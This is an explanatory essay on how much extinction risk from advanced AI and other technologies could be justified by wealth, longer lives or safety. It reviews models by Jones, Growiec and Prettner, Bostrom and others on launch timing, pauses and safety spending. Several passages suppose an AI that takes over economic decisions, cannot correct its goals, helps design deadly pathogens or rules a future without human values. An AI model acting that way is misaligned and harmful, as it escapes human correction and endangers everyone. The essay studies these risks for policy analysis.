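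The opposite can happen too. Sunstein describes an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeal court judge, about officials who began a project before studying its environmental effects. Breyer observed that administrators are less likely to tear down a nearly complete project than one they have just started. Engineers who finish building the system while they wait for the test might likewise launch it even after a bad result. If the background risk is 8% and the chance that they would ignore a bad result is above 52%, humanity would be safer if they gave up the system for good.

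Sunstein calls the benefit of giving up a future choice "precommitment value". His example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would choose badly once he heard the Sirens. Flexibility is worth having only if we can expect the people who will have it to use it well. A ban with a fixed review date and an independent panel to judge whether the test for lifting it has been met might keep most of the flexibility while guarding against poor use of it.

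It also matters who bears the burden of keeping society's options open, which Sunstein notes may fall mostly on poor people. If a government suspends virus research for ten years to learn more about its dangers, the patients who would have benefited from new vaccines also suffer a permanent loss.

### Can later generations be left to choose?

Some people use the same reasoning to argue for human survival, even if they are unsure that the future will be good. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on whether the future will be good. He mentions our treatment of animals as a reason for doubt, because people might treat artificial minds just as badly if they came to see them as tools. But wiser descendants can reconsider the question only if humanity survives, so on this argument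 even people with serious doubts should want to keep humanity alive for now.

An invented example shows how strong the argument could be. Suppose the future is equally likely to be good, valued at 100, or terrible, valued at −120, and that extinction is valued at zero. If nobody can change course, survival has an expected value of −10, so extinction would be slightly better. If later generations will recognize a terrible future in time and stop it, bringing its value to zero, the expected value of survival is 50. The ability to choose later therefore adds 60 to the expected value of survival, making it much better than extinction.

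In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask what later generations would need to choose well about settling other planets, which could spread happiness or suffering on an enormous scale. Those generations would have to surpass us in their values, their understanding of what settlement would be like, or their willingness to act on moral reasons. They would also have to resist strong economic pressure and coordinate well enough to stop every group that wanted to settle space, since any one group could start alone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think progress on all this is quite likely in many futures, but that leaving the choice to later generations has value only if they become good enough on every count to decide against settlement and enforce that decision.

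Their more damaging objection is that people with the wisdom and self-restraint to refuse a terrible future would probably have settled space decently anyway. The worst futures will probably be ruled by cruel or indifferent people, or by an AI that does not share human values, and such rulers would not use the option. The ability to choose is therefore most likely to be missing in the futures where it would do the most good.

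Suppose that, in the invented example, later generations would stop only one terrible future in ten, because in the other nine the people or machines in charge would not want to. The option is then worth 6 instead of 60, and the expected value of survival is −4, so the option no longer makes survival better than extinction. In their model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 90% chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and find that the option is worth 0.07. They call its value "fairly moderate" and rely mainly on other arguments for survival, one of which is that future people are much more likely to share our considered values than to hold the opposite ones.

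The essay *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* uses their objection to argue that nobody should count on later generations to prevent suffering on a vast scale. It recommends spending some effort now on making the future better if humanity survives, but does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction. A critic who goes further and welcomes extinction has to be confident that the future will be bad, and would be making an irreversible choice on evidence that is likely to improve.

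If a policy only exchanges one extinction risk for another, the option usually doesn't affect the ranking, because it changes K, the value given survival, equally under both policies. The exception is when K would be negative without the option, since a policy that made survival more likely would then do harm. The option matters more when a policy also changes who will be able to choose. Suppose the defensive system could end every other danger, but only if one government controlled the system permanently. Humanity would be more likely to survive, but later generations might be unable to correct mistakes, so the argument for keeping options open would count against the system.

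## How much extinction risk prosperity could justify

Binder's engineers accepted a risk of extinction to escape other dangers. A new technology might also seem worth some risk because it would make people much richer, which would raise K, the value given survival, even if it made nobody safer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk such a gain could justify. He uses his models to find which assumptions matter most, and says the models are not enough to decide whether to shut AI down.

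### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simplest model, a planner acting for everyone chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10%, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. It also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones made up for illustration. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant for ever.

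Write g for the yearly growth, δ for the yearly extinction risk and T for the number of years the AI runs. Consumption, c, then rises to e^(gT) times its present level, and the survival probability is e^(−δT). If death scores zero and u(c) is the value of a year lived at consumption c, the planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(c).

One more year of use costs δ × u(c), the added chance of losing everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

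u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, because a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. At a 1% risk, the danger in the first year of use is as bad as a 6% cut in consumption, but use raises consumption by 10%, so it is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the danger is as bad as a 12% cut, which outweighs the 10% gain, so the planner never starts.

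As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so even a planner who starts will eventually stop. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year. If today's consumption is 1, a year of life at consumption c is worth 6 + ln c years of consumption. This reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. Growing 55-fold at 10% a year takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

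The planner would start the AI at a yearly risk of 1%, but not at a yearly risk above 1.7%. Making the AI safer increases the total risk the planner accepts, because the planner responds by running it longer to get more growth. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the planner would run it for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%.

### Why great wealth may be worth little

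These results depend on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. At consumption level c, an extra unit is worth 1/c^γ, so doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit when γ is 1 (the logarithmic case) and quarters it when γ is 2. The coefficient is named for risk aversion because it also describes which gambles people would accept. Offered an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption, people with a γ of 1 would be indifferent, and people with a γ of 2 would refuse.

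When γ is 2, the value of a year in Jones's model is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

A year of life at today's consumption has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9. Utility is bounded at 7, so even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better. Jones (2025) explains the intuition in a set of slides, saying that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they already own.

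A year of life is now worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a total risk of about 4%. When γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate corresponds to a γ of 1.5, at which the planner would run the AI for about eight years and accept a risk of 8%.

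Faster growth does not change the acceptable risk much. In a second model by Jones, the planner must either adopt the AI permanently or never adopt it, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Consumption grows by 2% a year without the AI. Deaths and impatience together make each year count for 2% less than the one before. When γ is 2, the planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9% for permanent growth of 10% a year, and up to 7.1% for infinite consumption tomorrow.

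We can check the second figure by hand. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, infinite consumption raises the score from 6 to 7, so the break-even risk is 1/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which halves the break-even risk to about 7%. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

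### Why longer lives are different

An AI able to transform the economy might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
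|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The value of extra years of life is not capped in the way the value of extra consumption is. Jones says these years are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how long people can expect to live. With the future discounted as before, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 50 to about 67 discounted years, which alone would justify a 25% extinction risk. An AI that halved the death rate and left growth at 2% would justify about 26%, so when γ is 2 or more, nearly all the tolerance for risk comes from medicine.

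The planner should count only the medical progress that people would not get otherwise. If ordinary research would halve the death rate anyway, but 50 years later, the 29% in the table would fall to about 20%.

### How much worse is death than poverty?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner should accept far less risk. They imagine an AI that takes over the main economic decisions and raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. In their main case, where γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance that the takeover kills everyone immediately. The limit rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about one in 87,000 when γ is 2.

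Growiec and Prettner also consider delayed disasters, such as an AI that starts with good goals but cannot correct them when circumstances change. If the takeover were certain to end in extinction, their planner would accept the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk of extinction kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would reject the AI.

Most of the difference from Jones comes from the utility each model assigns to death. Jones starts from the value of life that American policymakers use, which makes a year of life worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner assign death the same utility as life at bare subsistence. Their published limits fit a present level of consumption about 47,000 times subsistence, as if an American could survive on roughly a dollar a year. At a γ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption.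 Replacing that figure with Jones's six, while keeping all their other assumptions, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

### Giving up prosperity to reduce the risk

People can also trade consumption for safety. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with logarithmic utility would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

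Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion while counting only people now alive. He compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of national income to fight the pandemic. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income.

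In the main case of Jones's March 2025 draft, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also tries ten million combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of national income across them, but it is zero in a third of the cases, mainly because the risk is low or the spending achieves little.

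The draft's inputs do not support the 15.8% figure. Spending 15.8% of consumption each year for ten years would cost each person about $88,000, or 1.6 years of consumption. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The model treats the decade of spending as a single year when comparing it with the value of a whole life.

If we count the cost in all ten years, the main case justifies no spending for the sake of people now alive, but it justifies about 5% of national income a year if the planner also values a future population as large as today's. A higher starting risk justifies more spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a starting risk of 5%, spending about 8% of national income a year would be worthwhile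 even if the planner values only people now alive.

### What people say they would accept

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample how much extinction risk they would take in exchange for great wealth or longer lives. The online poll *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how likely doom would have to be before developing human-level AI became unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people replied, and they did not all mean extinction by "doom". The poll's author answered 80%, partly because he thought people might still live well after losing control to an AI. One critic objected to the question, comparing it to asking what share of the world's population someone is willing to kill in expectation.

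In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 30% of Americans said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Some may have been objecting to unemployment or to machines making decisions, so their answer is only indirect evidence of the most extinction risk they would accept.

*For Shorter or Poorer* surveyed 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries about trading length of life against poverty. On average, they would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. This suggests that a year in poverty is worth at most half as much to them as a year out of it, or two-thirds as much if the extra year would also be spent in poverty. Someone with those values who expected to be poor for life should accept at least a 33% to 50% risk of death to escape poverty permanently. But the respondents were considering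 individual lives and were not asked about risking everyone else's.

In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 157 participants make 100 choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. The risky lottery paid ten times as much on average if they survived, but each play had a 5% chance of "extinction", which ended all further earnings. When participants could keep what they had already won, they chose the risky lottery about 47% of the time halfway through, although the best strategy was to play safe until round 56. When extinction also wiped out their past winnings, the share was only 10%. People may therefore respond more strongly to losing what they have than to losing future gains, which fits the neglect of later generations that Schubert and colleagues found. However, the sums were small, and participants' choices affected only their own earnings.

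### Do future generations change the answer?

In Jones's simplest model, the discount rate does not affect the planner's decision, even if discounting gives later generations too little weight. Extinction would prevent those generations from living, but success would make them rich, so giving them more weight increases the harm and the benefit of running the AI equally. Under logarithmic utility, a planner who cared about everyone equally would still run it for 40 years.

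The objection is much stronger if people would grow rich without the AI. An online extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, allows consumption to grow by 2% a year when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. When γ is 2, a planner who discounts the future by 2% or 4% a year should never start it.

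The same is true of infinite consumption. If γ is 2 and growth is 2% a year, people will within 200 years have 98% of everything that wealth can add to a year of life. The AI would therefore bring the gain forward by a couple of centuries but put every later century at risk. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 0.7% if the planner discounts the future by 0.1% a year, and to 0.07% at 0.01% a year. As Jones points out, it falls to zero in the limit as the discount rate approaches zero.

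Longer lives appear to reverse this. When Jones gives the future much more weight and the AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This happens because he keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another example, the number of births each year is fixed, so doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept a 50% risk. Both results assume that longer lives increase the number of people alive. If the world could support only a fixed population, longer lives would mean fewer births, and a planner who valued every year of life equally would see no benefit. Someone who counts only people alive today, as Bostrom does in his life-expectancy model, would still see a large benefit.

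Jones also notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Anyone who agrees with Parfit should set a lower limit on acceptable extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary reason to treat extinction differently from individual deaths. A person's children can outlive them, but extinction leaves no descendants, so we should not assume that the risks people accept for themselves are acceptable for humanity.

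### Who gains, and who decides?

Jones's planner also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Suppose everyone starts with today's average consumption, and an AI gives a tenth of them limitless wealth while the rest stay as they are. When γ is 2, the average value of a year rises from 6 to 6.1. If consumption would otherwise stay the same, this gain justifies an extinction risk of 1.6%, compared with 14% if everyone got limitless wealth, and nine people in ten would run that 1.6% risk for no benefit.

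Even if everyone's consumption rose by the same percentage, rich and poor people would disagree about how much extinction risk to accept. With the same γ of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would want to start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%. The limit would be 1.7% for the average American and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average.

In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from a Stanford research institute, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs building AI, who may be the ones making this choice, may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner have the same worry about company heads and political leaders, who may also feel forced to take the risk because their rivals will. If so, a model with a logarithmic planner may be more useful for predicting what these people will do than for judging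 what they should do.

### If the alternative is also dangerous

In all these calculations, a world that rejects the AI faces no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, however, argue that stagnation is not safe. We can add a background hazard of 0.1% a year to Jones's second model. The table shows the highest one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth when γ is 2 and the AI doesn't lengthen lives.

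| Background hazard | Planner discounts by 2% a year | Planner discounts by 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% a year, which the AI leaves unchanged | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% a year, which the AI ends | 9.6% | 51% |

A hazard that the AI leaves in place barely changes how much extinction risk is worth accepting, because Growiec and Prettner treat it as a slightly higher discount rate. The acceptable risk rises sharply if the AI would end the hazard, especially for the patient planner, who would accept a 51% risk for safety and growth together but only about 1% for growth alone.

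Growiec and Prettner doubt that this could justify much risk in practice, because they think a badly designed AI is far more dangerous than the background hazard it might remove. They also warn that an AI could raise the background hazard, for example by designing deadly pathogens. If it doubled the hazard to 0.2% a year, the impatient planner would accept a launch risk of only 0.3%, and the patient planner would reject the AI even if launching it carried no risk.

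## Counting only people alive now, or everyone who could live

Jones's patient planner would accept much less extinction risk in exchange for wealth than his impatient one, because the patient planner cares more about people who will live later. Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who may come to exist.

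People who hold person-affecting views often argue that a couple who decide against having a child make nobody worse off, however happy the child would have been. On such a view, extinction is terrible because it would kill 8 billion people, and the loss of later generations does not make it worse. Bostrom thinks this may be one part of a more plausible view, rather than the whole truth about ethics, and he wants to know what it implies.

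### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average living person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy at a constant death rate is one divided by the rate, which gives about 1,400 years.

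If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

For the general formula, write m₀ and m₁ for the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and w₀ and w₁ for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching is better than never launching when

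x < 1 − (w₀ × m₁) / (w₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would be 98.6%. The length of life matters much more. If success added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

### How long to wait for a safer system

Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. Binder posed the same problem, but with the yearly chance that humanity dies out, perhaps 0.1%, as the background risk. Bostrom uses the yearly chance that a living person dies of any cause, which is 2.5% for someone with 40 years left, so a year of waiting carries about 25 times as much background risk.

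If the launch risk falls at a proportional rate of r a year, people should launch once it reaches

x = (m₀ − m₁) / (r + m₀).

This is the formula for partial success in Binder's model, with personal death rates in place of humanity's hazard rates. When safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is 18.6%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting cuts it to 45%, which adds 70 years to average life expectancy. Waiting that year also takes about 17 years off the average, because 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. As the risk falls, each further year of waiting reduces it by less, and after 9.4 years, when the risk reaches 18.6%, the gain no longer exceeds the loss.

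Under Binder's rule, people would wait nearly four decades from the same starting point before launching, and humanity would have a 95% chance of reaching safety. Launching after 9.4 years would lower that chance to about 81%.

The best delay is short when safety work is very fast and also when it is very slow. From a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but real. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 31 years, although his table mistakenly lists 14.

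He then adds assumptions one at a time. The table shows the best delay when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Risk at launch, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| People also discount later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
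| Life after launch is also twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18. If nobody can make the system safer, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

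The better life would be after the launch, the less time people should wait before launching. But even if that life were infinitely good, they should not launch at a risk above 34% in this case, because waiting would improve their chance of reaching it. If life would improve enough, discounting the future shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

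The last row applies if an extra decade matters more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economics, and the effect is much weaker than the curvature Jones uses for consumption. People with these preferences would still refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

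### Who wants to launch early

These are averages over everyone now alive, and people with different numbers of years left to live should want different launch dates. Under the first row's assumptions, someone with ten years left should accept a launch risk of 48%, and someone with 60 years left should accept 13%. If the risk started at 50%, the person with ten years left would wait about four months, and the person with 60 years left would wait nearly 13 years.

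People who are sick, poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom therefore argues that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier. He expects people's concern for their relatives roughly to cancel out, because grandparents may prefer a later date for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake.

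The planner would wait much longer if living past 70 or so added little to a person's life, because young people would then have most of their lives to lose and old people would have little to gain. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

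### Building quickly, then pausing

So far, safety work has proceeded at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once the system exists, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help them. After that burst, the remaining problems would be harder and progress would slow.

In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 10% a year in the meantime. Once they have built it, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. In those first 3.6 months the risk falls by 30%, which would take about three and a half years at the earlier rate.

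The best pause after completion is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and three years if it starts at 80%. If developers could also build the system faster, the best plan at a starting risk of 20% is to skip as much of the five years as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of progress, and the rates in his scenarios are assumptions.

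Changes in the death rate around the time of completion could also alter the length of the pause. If nearly finished systems helped people make bioweapons and the death rate doubled, the three-year pause would shrink to 1.3 years. If medicine, without superintelligence, cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the pause at a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to about six.

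Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might drive the work to less careful developers or become permanent. If computers kept improving during the pause, it might end in a sudden and dangerous leap in capabilities. He thinks the safest pause is one in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, since it ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that any lead is currently only a few months.

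### What safety tests add

In his last model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 95% risk will nearly always fail. But a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk eight times in ten, so a single pass barely helps researchers tell those two apart.

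With testing, people can decide when to launch based on the results. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where the system already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people launch sooner when a system keeps passing tests.

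In both scenarios, testing makes people alive now better off on average. In the second, it also makes extinction more likely, because launching two years earlier adds 1.5 percentage points of launch risk and avoids only about 0.2 points of background risk, at 0.1% a year. Someone who wanted humanity to last as long as possible would use the same tests to justify waiting longer.

### How long a delay is worth a percentage point

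Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which takes an impersonal view and argues that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress for millions of years. If civilization could last a billion years, a delay of a million years would lose a thousandth of its future, while raising the chance of survival by a percentage point is worth about a hundredth of it.

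This leaves out the danger humanity faces while it waits. The table shows the longest delay worth accepting to cut the launch risk from 10% to 9%.

| Who counts, and the danger during the delay | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| People alive now, who die at a rate of 2.5% a year | 5.5 months |
| Everyone who could live, with an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year | 11 years |
| Everyone who could live, with natural extinction hazards only | 11,000 years |
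| Everyone who could live, with no danger and a billion-year future | 11 million years |

The figure in the millions therefore holds only if humanity is almost perfectly safe during the delay. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, an impersonal view justifies a delay of years or decades, as in Binder's model.

### Opposite verdicts on one policy

The five-year scenario shows how the two views can disagree about a real choice. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, and a government can help developers build the system almost immediately instead of in five years. In either case, the developers would then pause for the length of time that is optimal in Bostrom's model.

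| | Build quickly | Build at the default pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pause after completion | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
| Time until launch | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |
| Risk at launch | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Average life expectancy of people alive now | 1,215 years | 1,130 years |
| Humanity's survival probability | 89.4% | 91.3% |

People alive now would gain about 85 years each from building quickly. About 500 million more of them would live to see a successful launch, because fewer would die of ordinary causes first. For humanity as a whole, building quickly saves four years but lowers the chance of survival by nearly two percentage points.

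The two sides disagree about how much later generations matter, and neither is mistaken about the facts. The benefit to the 8 billion people alive now is about 680 billion years of life. A loss of 1.85 percentage points outweighs that benefit if the future after them would contain more than about 460 billion lives of 80 years each. If it would contain Bostrom's 10^16 lives, someone who gave each of them one twenty-thousandth of the weight of a present life should still prefer the slower pace.

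On an impersonal view, even the slower option is too fast. The best plan would be to take the full five years and then pause for another 6.3, which would lower the launch risk to 3.6% and raise the survival probability to about 95%.

### Objections to Bostrom's approach

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deny responsibility for reckless advice. If readers object, Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does say explicitly that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also offers his paper's nautical slogan as a possible practical conclusion, and policymakers may remember only the slogan. Haggstrom had been just as uneasy about an impersonal calculation of Bostrom's, which valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. He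 did not want politicians to take it literally.

He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. Requiring consent does not settle what should happen in the meantime, since people who die during a long delay may not have agreed to the delay either.

Other critics doubt that the model captures what living people want. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit points out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argues that if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, nearly all politicians would call it a catastrophe, yet there would be little harm under a model that counts only the well-being of existing people. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their present citizens than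 on people who might live in the distant future. The commenter answers that caring less about the future is very different from not caring at all.

In the model, a little concern for the future makes a large difference. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and only years of life count. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

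The same commenter complains that, by this reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tenuous chance of immortality. The simple model supports such a gamble only if the chance of success is at least one in 35. But it would still have supported our ancestors in accepting a 95% chance of extinction for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years, and if they had taken that gamble, we would probably not exist.

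The 97% limit also leaves out some possible outcomes. Several readers think medicine might greatly extend lives without superintelligence. If people now alive had a 30% chance of a life expectancy of 1,400 years that way, the limit would fall to 68%. Others fear failures worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

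### Would it be right to kill most people so that a few could live longer?

One commenter bases an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that his extinction risk could also represent the expected share of the population that the launch kills. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The simple model treats this as equivalent to a launch with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets that life expectancy. Most people would find the first launch horrifying, but the second may be worse for anyone who cares about later generations, because the first leaves 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

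Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years, though his later models include some of this. He adds that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the first deal leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

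The commenter answers that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. When these models favor launching at a 20% risk, they count that risk much like the certain death of a fifth of humanity, as does Jones's planner. Bostrom's reply gives reasons to find the first deal especially repugnant but does not make the second acceptable.

### Safety spending that both views support

The two views conflict when making the world safer shortens the lives of people alive now. Many precautions cost only money, and concern for living people may be enough to justify them. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the cost-benefit analysis governments use for road safety justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

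Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's risk estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They list measures the United States could take, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

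A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which reduces it to $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive, so the measures are worth their cost even if we ignore the benefits to later generations.

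The reduction in risk is the least well-supported estimate. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. If we count only Americans now alive, the measures would still break even if they lowered the risk by 0.08 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, the department's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be about 20 times the cost.

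Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on the enormous value of future generations, which they think demands too much. It implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, perhaps by cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would not keep such a government in office. Shulman and Thornley believe that a policy guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much as one guided by the value of future generations. That is plausible where cheap precautions account for most of the reduction, but less so where the main way to lower the risk is to delay a technology that could save the lives of people alive now, as in Bostrom's scenario.

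Shulman and Thornley give the example of a refuge designed to help civilization recover after a disaster, which they say ordinary analysis would undervalue. A refuge would save few people now alive, but it could lower the chance that survivors never rebuild. They think governments should spend as much on refuges as present citizens are willing to pay, and that people who care about the distant future should try to persuade others to pay more.

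## Trading the chance of survival against how good the future is

People who agree that everyone counts, including later generations, can still disagree about a policy that makes humanity more likely to survive but makes its future worse. Most of the policies discussed so far changed only P, the probability of survival. Jones's AI also changed K, the value of the future if humanity survives, but only through wealth and longer lives. A policy can also change K by making the surviving society less free or more cruel.

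### Splitting a policy's value in two

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies how to improve the long-term future, separates the two effects. Write P₀ and K₀ for the survival probability and the value given survival without the policy, and P₁ and K₁ for the same quantities with it. The policy changes expected value by

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

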